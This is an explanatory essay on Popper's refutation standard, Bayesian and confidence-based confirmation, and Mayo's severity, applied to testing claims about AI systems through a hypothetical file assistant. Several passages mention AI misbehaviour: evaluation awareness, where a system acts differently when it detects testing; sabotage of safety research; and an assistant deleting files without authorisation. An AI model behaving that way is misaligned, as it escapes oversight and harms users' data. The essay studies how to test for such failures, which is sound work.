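# Refutation and confirmation as standards for claims about how an AI system behaves

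## Kinds of claim about a system's behaviour, and what a finite record can settle

Refutation and confirmation are two standards for justifying a general claim from a limited number of observations. Under refutation, which the philosopher Karl Popper set out in the 1930s, people may hold a claim as long as serious attempts to show it false have failed. Under confirmation, they may hold it because the observations make it probable or put a bound on how often it can turn out wrong. Developers, testers and regulators of AI systems need such a standard because they make general claims ("it does not do X", "it does X less than once in a thousand uses") after watching a system a few hundred or a few thousand times, and the public then uses the system many millions of times.

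For example, an AI assistant might find, summarise, rename and move a company's files, and delete them when someone with the authority to do so asks. Before release, testers give it 3,000 tasks and check after each one whether it has deleted a file without authorisation, and it never has. In use, the assistant will carry out a million tasks a day, so the test equals a little over four minutes of ordinary work. What may the company now claim about unauthorised deletion?

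A trial is one run of the system under stated conditions, which testers score as a failure or not. A clean record is a series of trials without a failure. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, ends in failure. This rate depends on how the trials are drawn, so the assistant will have one failure rate on ordinary office requests and another on requests that somebody wrote to trick it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the test procedure or the scoring rule also changes the rate, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the rate on ordinary requests is one in 10,000. The company would then lose files about a hundred times a day, but the assistant would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a failure.

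### Four kinds of claim

The company could make any of four different kinds of claim about deletion, and the same evidence bears on each of them differently.

| Kind of claim | Wording for the file assistant | One observed failure | 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | It never deletes a file without authorisation, whatever the input | Refutes it | Do not prove it |
| Existence | At least one input makes it delete a file without authorisation | Proves it | Do not refute it |
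| Rate | It deletes without authorisation in fewer than one task in 1,000 | Strictly, settles nothing | Strictly, settle nothing |
| Disposition | It leaves files alone because it is aligned with its developers' intentions | Depends on the cause of the failure | Fit the claim, and fit rival explanations too |

The universal claim that the assistant never deletes without authorisation denies the existence claim that there is some input on which it does. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, likewise read the laws of physics as prohibitions, so that the conservation of energy amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. One accepted report of the forbidden event refutes the universal claim and proves the matching existence claim. Nobody can prove the universal claim or refute the existence claim by searching, because nobody can search everywhere. In an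 example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none somewhere else. Popper calls both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable". An unauthorised deletion on trial 3,001 would refute "never" and establish "it can happen", while a clean trial would settle neither.

The company can prove the more modest claim that the assistant deleted nothing without authorisation in these 3,000 tasks. Popper called such claims numerically universal. They cover a finite list that someone could check item by item, as does the claim that no human being now alive is taller than eight feet. The claim "never, whatever the input" covers an unlimited class for practical purposes, even though the possible inputs to a computer program are in principle finite in number. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible requests of just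 twenty lower-case letters, and testers checking a million a day would need 2 × 10²² days to get through them. Many AI systems also choose their output partly at random, so one clean run on an input does not settle what the next run on the same input will do.

A single failure refutes a "never" claim only once people accept it as a failure. The company can reply that the log is faulty, or that the user's request to "tidy up" counted as permission. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) reprints a passage in which Popper concedes that defenders of a theory can always call the experimental result unreliable. Testers can make such disputes harder to start by writing down before the test what counts as authorisation.

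An existence claim becomes refutable when someone narrows it enough. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. No failed search could refute the bare claim that such an element exists somewhere, and the searches did fail until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Similarly, no amount of testing can refute the claim that some input causes the assistant to make a deletion. But if the claim is that a request to free up disk space in this folder will cause a deletion at least once in the next 50 runs, then 50 runs without a deletion refute it.

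A finite record can neither prove nor refute a rate claim, so logically such a claim is in a worse position than "never", although people often turn to it because it looks weaker. Suppose the company claims a failure rate below one in 1,000 and the testers see ten failures in 3,000 trials. At a true rate just under one in 1,000, they should expect about three failures. Ten or more would still occur in roughly 0.1 per cent of such series, so the result counts heavily against the claim without contradicting it. A clean record is also inconclusive, since an assistant that fails once in a hundred tasks could complete 3,000 without failing, though the probability is below one in ten trillion. Popper saw this problem as a serious threat to his own account, because physicists do test statements about probabilities and reject some of them. He answered that they reject them by decision. They agree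 to treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as ruled out, which allows a rate claim to be "practically falsified", but somebody has to choose the threshold because logic does not supply it.

Disposition claims need a further step, from the behaviour to whatever produces it. The 3,000 clean trials are what one would expect if the assistant is aligned with its developers' intentions, but also if training only taught it to avoid the delete command in folders that look like the test folders, or if none of the tasks gave it a reason to delete anything. These explanations predict the same test results but different behaviour in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines two hypotheses about what lies behind a system's behaviour as equivalent under a given test if they assign the same probability to every set of results the test could produce. No rule that uses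 only the results can then choose between them. Santos-Grueiro's main concern is evaluation awareness, where a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, but hypotheses can also be equivalent because the test never gives the assistant a reason to delete anything.

A failure doesn't settle a claim about a disposition any more than a success does, since an assistant with good aims can still misread a file path. Careful evaluators therefore word such claims cautiously. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether several models would sabotage research on AI safety. They write only that the testing gives "initial evidence against" such propensities in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 Preview. They add that they tried a limited set of scenarios, that concerns about evaluation awareness complicate the results, and that they did not test other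 pathways to risk. This wording fits the evidence, which shifts the balance between explanations without singling one out.

### "It can" and "it cannot"

Claims about capabilities follow the same pattern. "The model can do X" is an existence claim, and one demonstration proves it, provided that the demonstration is genuine and the model did not, for instance, find the answer in its working folder. "The model cannot do X" is a universal claim that covers every prompt, every tool somebody might attach and any number of attempts. A single success would refute it, but no list of failed attempts can prove it, so a laboratory cannot prove in this way that its model lacks a dangerous ability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a difference between mainstream AI research, which has to show what a system can do, and alignment research, which has to show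 what a system cannot be made to do.

The advantage of "it can" is smaller than it looks. One success in a thousand attempts is enough to prove that a model can solve a problem. Someone who wants to rely on the model usually means more than that, and a claim such as "it solves such problems nine times out of ten" has the same difficulties as any other claim about rates.

### Herley's asymmetry

People who work on computer security have faced this problem for longer. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the observation that watching somebody break into a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Security concerns what will happen at any time in the future, and the right attacker may still break a system that nobody has broken yet.

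Most practitioners would grant that nobody can observe that a system is safe. Herley draws the consequence that no observation can refute a claim that a certain feature is necessary for safety. Suppose an expert tells the company that its assistant is not safe unless a human confirms every deletion. To refute this, the company would have to produce an assistant that is safe without confirmation. It can produce one that has worked without confirmation for a year and lost nothing, but the expert can answer that the loss has not happened yet. By contrast, a single unauthorised deletion that gets past the confirmation step would refute the claim that confirmation is *sufficient*.

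New evidence can therefore justify adding a safeguard but never removing one, so safeguards accumulate. Herley's examples are about passwords. Advisers told users to choose long passwords with special characters, change them regularly, never write them down and use a different one for every account. Herley found no organisation that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes or with testable claims. To follow the last rule alone for 100 accounts, with randomly chosen 40-bit passwords, a user would have to memorise 4,525 random bits. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he says that the field got much of its password advice wrong and took decades to notice because nothing could have revealed the error.

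Weakening "necessary" to "an improvement" does not by itself make the claim testable. If the company compares assistants with and without the confirmation step and finds no difference in losses, a defender can say that the step is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, the company can test the claim that, over 100,000 clean-up requests, assistants without the confirmation step will lose more files than assistants with it. If the losses are about equal, that claim has failed. The argument also depends on the claim having no time limit. Anyone can check "No unauthorised deletion in the next thirty days" on the thirty-first day, although by then it is a claim about the past.

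A company might remove an assistant's permission to delete files at the operating-system level and conclude by pure logic that the assistant will never delete one. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, stress that deduction gives certainty only about whatever satisfies its assumptions, and that observation is needed to determine whether a real machine does. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives an example. Researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, keeps confidential information confidential. The core had 8,700 lines of code and the proof 200,000. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets anyway by measuring small differences in processor timing, which the proof did not cover. Removing the permission is still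 worthwhile because it replaces a universal claim about a poorly understood AI model with a universal claim about a much better understood piece of software.

### Hume's problem and the two standards

David Hume asked the underlying question in 1748. Bread has nourished people so far, and he wanted to know what reasoning leads them to expect the same of the next loaf. His *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* considers two kinds and rejects both. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in geometry, cannot rule out that the next loaf will poison, because one can imagine this without contradiction. Reasoning from experience always assumes that the future will resemble the past, and defending that assumption by its past success would be "going in a circle". Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the assumption the uniformity principle and presents the argument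 as a dilemma in which neither kind of reasoning can support the principle. Hume accepted that people draw such conclusions and did not advise them to stop. He also asked why a hundred similar cases should support a conclusion that one case does not, and the same question applies to running 3,000 trials of a system instead of one.

Hume's problem of induction arises in current work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a company that has run two earlier versions of a model for over a year without trouble. The new version does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks, so the company infers that it is safe too. Like Hume's expectation that bread will nourish him because it has before, this inference assumes that the future will resemble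 the past, but it also assumes that the new version will behave like the earlier ones. Even a single version may behave differently in testing and in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults of AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

Popper's standard does not use this inference. Investigators propose a claim as a guess, deduce what they should observe if it is true, and look for observations that contradict it. If they find one and accept it, they give up the claim. If they search hard and find none, the claim is corroborated, which for Popper means that it has survived severe tests so far. Corroboration does not, in his view, establish the claim as true "or even as merely 'probable'", and the next test may refute it. Under this standard, the company may continue to hold that "the assistant never deletes without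 authorisation" after 3,000 clean trials, if those trials were serious attempts to make the assistant delete without authorisation.

The confirmation standard keeps the inference but draws a weaker conclusion. One reply to Hume that Henderson lists is that we need only show that the next loaf is likely to nourish, not that it will. Two families of statistical methods quantify this. Bayesian methods start from a probability for the claim and revise it in light of the evidence. Confidence-based methods compute an upper limit on the failure rate and guarantee a cap on how often such limits will be wrong. Either way, the company stops asserting "never" and reports how probable its claim is, or how high the failure rate could be, given 3,000 clean trials and some assumptions about how the testers chose them.

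### The basic calculations

Both families of method usually begin from independent trials, meaning that the result of one trial doesn't change the probability of failure in another. The probability that none of several independent trials fails is the product of their separate probabilities of success. If an assistant fails one task in ten, it completes one task without failure with probability 0.9, two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. In real tests, the trials are often not independent. If an assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, then ten copies of one request are a single trial. Kaur adds that an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, shaping each according to the last reply, has also run only one trial.

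Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability. The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two rival hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose an assistant is either careful, failing in one task in 100, or careless, failing in one in ten, and a tester sees ten clean trials. A careful assistant produces that result with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 and a careless one with probability 0.35, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.6 in favour of the assistant being careful. A tester who began with even odds now has odds of 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72 per cent. A more suspicious colleague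 who began with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 per cent) agrees on the ratio but arrives at 0.65 to 1, or 39 per cent, because the starting odds were lower.

If exactly one of the ten trials had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been about 4.2 in favour of the "careless" hypothesis. But a failure does not always count against the safer hypothesis. Kaur compares failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent over 520 trials. We would expect about five failures at the first rate and two or three at the second, so a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. The same failure would refute the claim that the system never fails, so people who disagree about what one bad result means are quite often arguing about different claims.

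The likelihood ratios for positive and negative results differ most when the claim is about a capability. Suppose a procedure reports an ability 5 per cent of the time when the model lacks it, and almost always when the model has just shown it. A confirmed demonstration then has a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.05 = 20 in favour of the model having the ability. If even a model with the ability would rarely show it, a failed test is almost as probable for a capable model as for an incapable one. Kaur puts the ratio in that case at about 1, which is almost no evidence. With Santos-Grueiro's equivalent hypotheses the ratio is exactly 1 on every trial, so even a million trials do not change the odds between them.

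A confidence level describes a method, not a hypothesis. A method for setting an upper limit on the failure rate has a confidence level of 95 per cent if, whatever the true rate is, the limit falls below it no more than 5 per cent of the time. After ten clean independent trials, such a method gives a limit of 26 per cent. If the true rate were 30 per cent, that limit would be wrong, but a tester would rarely state it, because the probability of ten clean trials would be only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. The calculation needs no prior, but it does not give the probability that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, which would require one. For the file assistant's 3,000 clean trials, the same method gives a limit of about one in 1,000, which at a million tasks a day still allows for about a thousand unauthorised deletions daily.

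## Popper's standard: holding a claim because attempts to refute it have failed

Popper's standard lets the company keep saying "never" after 3,000 trials without a deletion, provided that its testers were seriously trying to cause one. The difficulties are deciding how hard the testers must try and how far someone who has to act on a surviving claim can rely on it.

### From conjecture to corroboration

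Popper's procedure in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* begins with a conjecture. He holds that no logical method produces new ideas and that an idea's origin has no bearing on its merit, so a claim about an AI assistant may come from an engineer or a sales brochure. He cares instead about how much the claim rules out. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so nobody could refute it. "The assistant seldom deletes files it shouldn't" rules out very little. "The assistant never deletes files it shouldn't" rules out every unauthorised deletion, in any folder and however the request is worded, which gives testers many ways to refute it. Popper prefers bold claims like this because they contain more information about the world.

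Testers then deduce a prediction from the claim. A universal claim implies no particular event by itself, so they have to add a description of the circumstances, which Popper calls the initial conditions. Suppose a folder holds a budget file, and a user who has no right to delete it asks for more disk space. Together with the company's claim, this implies that the budget file will still be there when the task ends. Popper advises investigators to choose predictions that do not follow from what people already accept, and above all those that contradict it. If everyone at the company expects the assistant to give way to a user who pretends to be the chief executive, the prediction that it will not give way is a good test, while the prediction that it will leave files alone when summarising a memo is a poor one.

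If the budget file disappears, the testers reject the claim; otherwise, the claim has passed for now. How well corroborated it is then depends much more on how severe the tests were than on how many there were. Popper points out that people have seen many black crows, while only a few experiments have measured the charge of the electron, yet the physicists' value is better corroborated than "all crows are black". Repeating a test adds less each time, whereas a test in a new area can add a lot. By this reasoning, 3,000 memo summaries corroborate the company's claim less than fifty ingenious attempts to talk the assistant into deleting something. The philosopher Deborah Mayo later defined severity more exactly as the probability that a test would have exposed the claim if it were false.

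### The degree of corroboration

In 1934 Popper thought nobody could put a number on corroboration. He changed his mind in the 1950s and published a formula for it, which he reprinted in an appendix to the English edition of his book. In the formula, x is the claim and y is the report of the test results. P(y) is the probability of those results before anyone knows whether the claim is true, and P(y | x) is their probability if the claim is true.

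E(x, y) = (P(y | x) − P(y)) / (P(y | x) + P(y))

C(x, y) = E(x, y) × (1 + P(x) × P(x | y))

E measures how well the claim explains the results. It is large when the claim makes the results nearly certain and they would otherwise be surprising. C, the degree of corroboration, runs from −1, when the results contradict the claim, up to a maximum of 1 − P(x). The second factor in C is a correction that is close to 1 for bold claims.

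Suppose testers try to provoke deletions with difficult requests in English and twenty other languages, and none of the requests succeeds. Before the test, people at the company gave this result a probability of only 0.2. The table compares two claims, using made-up but consistent probabilities.

| | "It never deletes without authorisation, in any language" | "It never deletes without authorisation when asked in English" |
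|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the clean result if the claim is true | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the test | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Degree of corroboration | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The claim about all languages implies the claim about English, so it can never be more probable, whatever the evidence. But it is better corroborated, because it also predicted the results in the other twenty languages, which the claim about English doesn't cover. This is Popper's main reason for denying that corroboration is a probability. Someone who wanted claims to be as probable as possible would assert as little as possible, such as "it will either delete the file or not", which has a probability of 1 and a degree of corroboration of 0. In Popper's view, scientists instead want highly informative claims that have stood up to tests.

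He also gives a proof that uses a die. Learning that the next throw will be an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The information counts against "not a six", but that is still the more probable statement. If the degree to which evidence supports a statement were simply the statement's probability, the information would support "not a six" more strongly than "six". Popper's formula gives 0.35 for "six" and −0.17 for "not a six". The proof is an argument against equating support with the resulting probability, but not against measuring it by the *change* in probability, as users of likelihood ratios do, since they get the same order as Popper.

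The formula is harder to apply to the company's 3,000 tasks. For a universal law that has passed n severe tests, Popper calculates a degree of n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one test, 0.83 after ten and 0.9993 after 3,000. He assumes that every possible number of failures from 0 to n was equally probable beforehand, so a clean record had a probability of only 1/(n + 1). That would be a strange assumption about routine office work. If the company was already 95 per cent sure that the assistant would get through these tasks without a deletion, the same clean record gives a degree of about 0.03. The degree depends almost entirely on how probable the clean record was beforehand, and the company can't learn that from the record itself.

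Popper cared less about the exact formula than about the conditions that any such measure should meet, and he called this way of calculating corroboration very crude for non-statistical theories. He also insisted that C measures corroboration only if y is a report of sincere attempts to overthrow the claim, and that sincerity can't be expressed in a formula. A company therefore can't cite a degree of 0.9993 as proof that it sincerely tried to refute its claim, and an outsider would have to look at the tests to judge whether it did.

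### What counts as a refutation

A single unauthorised deletion contradicts the claim that an AI system never makes one. But Popper does not think scientists should give up a theory because of a few stray observations. He asks for a reproducible effect, described by a modest hypothesis that has itself passed tests. His reason is that an investigator who sees something once and cannot reproduce it has no way to tell whether it happened or the observation was a mistake.

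This requirement is hard to meet when a system's output varies from run to run. Suppose a certain request leads an assistant to delete a file once in 500 runs on average, and testers see it happen. If they repeat the request 500 times, they have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no deletion. They would need about 1,500 repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing another. Failing to reproduce the deletion in a few dozen attempts is therefore very weak evidence that it never happened. If one task in 10,000 contains such a request, an assistant that carries out a million tasks a day will delete a file this way about every five days.

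The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often people must reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases they need not do so even once. If someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, and a visitor arrives to find that the birds have died, the visitor can still question witnesses and read documents. Popper requires that other people can check the report. With the file assistant, they can examine the command log, the backup and the exact text of the request. If together these show that the assistant issued the delete command and that nobody had authorised it, we no longer need to worry about an observational mistake, and the claim that the assistant "never" does this is false even if the deletion never recurs.

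Reproduction matters more for what the company does next. Engineers can use a hypothesis such as "on this request, with these settings, the assistant deletes the file at least once in 1,000 runs" to decide where to look and to test a repair. The owner has lost the file whether or not anyone can reproduce the deletion, so a company has less excuse than a physicist for setting aside a single event.

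### Refuting a claim about a rate

No finite record can contradict a claim about how often something happens, so Popper adds a rule that makes such claims refutable. Under this rule, no one may explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. Without it, people could attribute anything to chance. Popper shows that they could even "explain" the law of gravity as a long run of coincidences among randomly moving particles, if the universe lasts long enough.

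Suppose the testers find ten failures in 3,000 trials, and a defender of the claim "fewer than one in 1,000" says this was bad luck that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The testers draw another 3,000 tasks and again find at least ten failures. If the claim were true, the probability of both results would be roughly one in a million, and Popper's rule no longer allows the defender to appeal to luck. Popper accepts that very improbable things happen, but says that nobody can make them happen again at will.

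Popper argues that in physics it hardly matters where people draw the line for "too improbable", because the numbers of molecules are so large. The same would be true of an assistant tested in three million trials. Suppose the claim is that it fails once in 1,000 trials. If the testers reject the claim whenever the result has a probability below 1 per cent, they need about 3,130 failures. If they demand a probability below one in a million, they need about 3,260, only 4 per cent more. With 3,000 trials, the two thresholds require nine and fifteen failures. Tests of AI systems are often closer to the smaller size, where Popper's argument doesn't apply and the choice of threshold can decide whether the claim is rejected. The testers should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results.

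A rate claim can also gain corroboration, if the report is precise and the sample large. Popper's example is the claim that a coin is fair. If a million tosses give between 498,650 and 501,350 heads, the degree of corroboration is 0.995. If a hundred tosses give between 37 and 63 heads, the result is just as probable for a fair coin, at about 99.3 per cent in both cases, but many unfair coins would produce it too. By his formula the degree is then only 0.57. (He prints 0.76, apparently because he dropped a factor of two.)

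### When the fault lies in the test

When a theory and other assumptions together imply a prediction that turns out to be false, at least one of those premises must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. Popper accepts this point, which philosophers call the Duhem problem after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who discussed it in 1906.

Suppose the checking program reports after one task that the budget file is gone. The prediction that it would still be there depended on the company's claim, but also on the assumptions that the file was in the folder at the start, that no other program could touch it, and that the program checked the right place. In this case the script that resets the folders between tasks deleted the file, not the assistant. The script sometimes starts too early and wipes a folder that the assistant is still using.

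The testers can find this out because each assumption has consequences of its own. They can run the set-up with the assistant switched off. If files still disappear, the reset script is deleting them. The command log should also show no delete command from the assistant. Popper suggests blaming the newest hypothesis when the rest of the system is already well corroborated, but he admits that investigators often have only their scientific instinct to go on. He also warns that the faulty assumption may look harmless. His example is Einstein, who made an advance by changing the concept of simultaneity, or what it means for two events to happen at the same time.

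A company has an obvious motive to suspect the reset script rather than its product. A clean result depends on similar assumptions, but nobody has the same motive to question them. The checker may miss real deletions because it is reading an old list of files, or the assistant may have lacked permission to delete anything in the test folders. Testers who examine the test setup only after a failure will correct only the mistakes that hurt the company's claim. They could address this by running the same checks on a random sample of clean trials.

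### Repairing a refuted claim

Once the testers have ruled out a faulty set-up, the company can still try to save its claim. Popper says people do this by adding an assumption for that purpose, altering a definition, or casting doubt on the experimenter or the theorist. None of these is illogical, so he forbids them by a rule of method. Investigators may add an assumption only if it makes the theory as a whole more testable.

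Suppose the assistant really did delete the budget file after a user wrote "I'm out of space, tidy up the third-quarter folder". The company installs a filter that blocks this sentence, and now claims that the assistant never deletes files without authorisation except in response to that request. The new claim rules out less than the old one and predicts nothing new. A user who writes "make some room in the third-quarter folder" may well lose the file in the same way, and the company can then add another exception. If it can keep adding exceptions, no deletion will ever refute its claim.

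The company might instead claim that the assistant *with the filter* never deletes without authorisation, whatever the request. This is as bold as the original claim, but it is about a different system. Popper says that investigators should examine a modified theory as if it were new, so the company cannot transfer the old corroboration to it. The obvious first test is to reword the sentence that the filter blocks. The company may also redefine authorisation to include "tidy up", but then too it has a new claim to test, and its customers may not agree with the definition.

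A better repair starts from a diagnosis. The engineers suspect that the assistant treats any complaint about lack of space as permission to delete. If they are right, the old version should also delete files after "the disk is full" or an automatic storage warning. The testers try both for the first time, and the old version deletes files in each case. The engineers retrain the assistant and predict that the new version will leave the files alone in all these cases, and in others that the testers think up without telling them. After this repair, there are more ways to refute the company's claim than before. Astronomers did something similar in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. They assumed there was another planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune.

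The line between the two kinds of repair is not sharp. Popper's example of a bad repair was the hypothesis that objects contract as they move, which physicists introduced to explain the result of Michelson and Morley's experiment on the speed of light. He first wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences, but later conceded that it had some. He still thought it less testable than Einstein's theory of relativity, and so more ad hoc.

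### Does corroboration give a reason to rely on a claim?

The company has now tested its claim severely, dealt honestly with the failures and retested the repaired assistant. Its managers want to know whether files will be safe tomorrow. Popper defines corroboration as a report of how a claim has stood up to tests up to a certain date. He wants people to attach that date to the verdict because later tests may change it.

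The American philosopher Wesley Salmon turned this into an objection at a conference in London in 1965. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) restates it as a dilemma for Popper: either science contains an essential element of induction, or it has no predictive content. In a passage reproduced in Conjectures and Refutations' *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020), Salmon compares two of Popper's answers. When people ask whether corroboration involves induction, Popper says that corroboration concerns only past performance. When they ask which theory to use for predictions, he tells them to prefer the best-tested one. But if past tests have no bearing on the future, it is hard to see why this is good advice.

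The philosopher Hilary Putnam made much the same objection in 1974. He argued that when scientists accept a law, they are telling other people to feel free to rely on it. Science would be unimportant, he argued, if surviving severe tests were no sign that a law would survive further ones, including those that come with practical use.

Suppose the company did all its testing in December, and someone suggests that the assistant deletes nothing without authorisation until 1 January and then deletes freely. This claim predicted every clean trial, as did the claim that the assistant never deletes without authorisation. Popper holds that universal claims about an unlimited range of cases have a prior probability of zero, and on that assumption his formula gives both claims the same degree of corroboration. Popper would call the rival ad hoc and prefer the simpler claim, but by "simpler" he means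 easier to refute. That is a good reason to test the simpler claim first, but it doesn't justify expecting the claim to hold in January.

Popper's supporters reply that a conjecture can yield predictions without induction. The statement "the assistant never deletes without authorisation" covers tomorrow, so a prediction about tomorrow follows from it by deduction. Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) adds that the belief in regularities is itself a conjecture, which people may keep for as long as it withstands criticism. This answers the charge that science would have no predictive content, but it doesn't help the managers choose which of two conjectures with opposite predictions for January to act on.

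Popper answered this with the advice that Salmon criticised. People have to choose, and he knew of no more rational way to do so than by a well-conducted critical discussion. Within physics he could also rely on a convention. He made it part of the meaning of "law of nature" that a law holds at all times and places, so if the sun failed to rise tomorrow, physicists would look for a new law that explained both the failure and all the earlier sunrises. Nobody can adopt such a convention for a commercial assistant, because the company may change the assistant next month and users will send it new kinds of requests.

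John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's in London, worked out a fuller reply. According to Salmon, Watkins denied that scientific reasoning relies on induction but maintained that it can still provide a basis for rational prediction, and Popper endorsed the reply. In outline, Watkins argued that people who must act have to use some hypothesis, and that when nothing better is available, it is rational to use the best corroborated one. This argument has some force when a company has to choose between two assistants, one of which has survived much harder tests. But the lack of a better hypothesis is a reason to use the best corroborated one only if corroboration is at least some guide to future behaviour, which is what Salmon was asking Watkins to show. The argument is weaker still when the company can also wait, or release the assistant without permission to delete.

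Alan Musgrave, who studied under Popper, separated two questions that the objection treats as one. The first is whether there is evidence that a claim is true or probable, and the second is whether there is a reason for the act of believing it. Musgrave grants that surviving criticism is not evidence that a claim is true or probable, but he holds that it is reasonable to believe a claim that has withstood serious criticism. On this view, the managers can defend their conduct if things go wrong, because they believed what a reasonable person would have believed after such tests. That defense could matter a good deal in an inquiry, but it gives customers no reason to expect to lose fewer files.

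David Miller, once Popper's research assistant and his co-author on an argument against inductive probability, concedes more than the others. He accepts that corroboration provides no reason to rely on a claim, and argues that rational people don't need such reasons. They make proposals, look for faults in them, and act on one that has survived. Tests are useful because they remove mistakes. This is the most consistent of the replies, and it clearly rules out releasing the version that deleted the budget file. It has more difficulty with an assistant that nobody has tested. No one has refuted the claim that this assistant is safe either, and if passing tests counts for nothing in favour of a claim, Miller cannot say that the tested assistant is the safer choice. He can object that the untested one has had no chance to show its faults. But that is a reason for caution only if an assistant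 that passed the tests is less likely to have such faults, and in that case passing the tests is evidence about how it will behave in future.

The replies do support a provisional kind of acceptance. When Popper says that scientists "accept" the best surviving theory, he means they select it for further criticism and for the severest tests they can design. A company can release an assistant on this basis if it keeps backups, watches for deletions and is ready to withdraw the product, because recovering from a refutation then takes only a few hours' work. If deletions are permanent, the company needs some idea of how many to expect before it can weigh them against the benefits, and it can't get that from a degree of corroboration.

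## Whether the test would have found the fault

Popper could not tell the company's managers why an assistant that has survived hard tests should go on behaving well. Deborah Mayo thinks people can have such a reason if they know the test was good at finding faults. If the test would very probably have caught a tendency to make unauthorised deletions, a clean record is evidence that the assistant has no such tendency. The company has learned little if the test would probably have missed it, because the record would probably have been clean either way.

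### Mayo's two conditions

*Error and Inference* (Robert, 2011), a critical review of a book that Mayo edited with the economist Aris Spanos, quotes the book's definition of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and if the test would very probably have produced results that agree with it less well had the claim been false. Severity is the probability in the second condition.

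The company has 3,000 clean trials and claims that the assistant fails in fewer than one task in 1,000. The record agrees with this claim. If the claim were false, the failure rate would be one in 1,000 or higher. At exactly one in 1,000, the probability that 3,000 independent tasks drawn at random would have included at least one failure is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

The probability is greater at any higher rate, so the claim has passed with a severity of at least 0.95. For the claim "fewer than one in 10,000", the same calculation gives a severity of 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.26.

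| Claim about the file assistant | Severity after 3,000 clean trials | Severity after one failure in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 100 tasks | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| Fewer than one in 500 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Fewer than one in 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Never | 0 | Refuted |

One failure lowers the severity for "fewer than one in 1,000" to 0.80, because an assistant that fails at a rate of one in 1,000 would fail at least twice in 80 per cent of such series. The severity for "fewer than one in 500" hardly changes. For "never", the severity is zero even if there are no failures, because if the claim is false, the true rate could be one in a billion, and 3,000 random tasks would almost certainly show no failure.

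Data can easily agree with a claim they haven't severely tested. Ten clean trials also agree with "fewer than one in 1,000", but with a severity of only 0.01. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, argue that standard statistical tests detect conflicts between data and claims but can't properly express support, even with severity added. They prefer a method that gives every claim two numbers, one for how possible it remains given the data and one for how much the data support it. Under both approaches, the ten trials leave the claim possible but almost unsupported.

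Popper had a measure of severity too. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, gives it as a ratio, where h is the claim, e the results and b the background knowledge that everyone accepts during the test:

severity = P(e | h, b) / P(e | b)

Popper's ratio compares the same two probabilities as E in his formula for corroboration, so it depends on how probable people thought the results were beforehand. If they gave a clean record a probability of only 0.2 because the requests were so devious, the ratio for the claim "never" is 5. The ratio therefore measures how surprising the results would be without the claim, unlike Mayo's severity, which measures how well the test could have exposed a fault.

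Popper's ratio and Mayo's severity disagree when the background knowledge is wrong. Suppose the checking program reads an old list of files and so reports "no deletions" whatever the assistant does. Testers who don't know this expect their devious requests to cause deletions, so the test scores 5 on Popper's ratio. Its severity in Mayo's sense is zero, because it could not have found a deletion. Popper would want critics to question the checker, and the ratio would also fall once they exposed the fault, but they would have no reason to look for it from the calculation alone.

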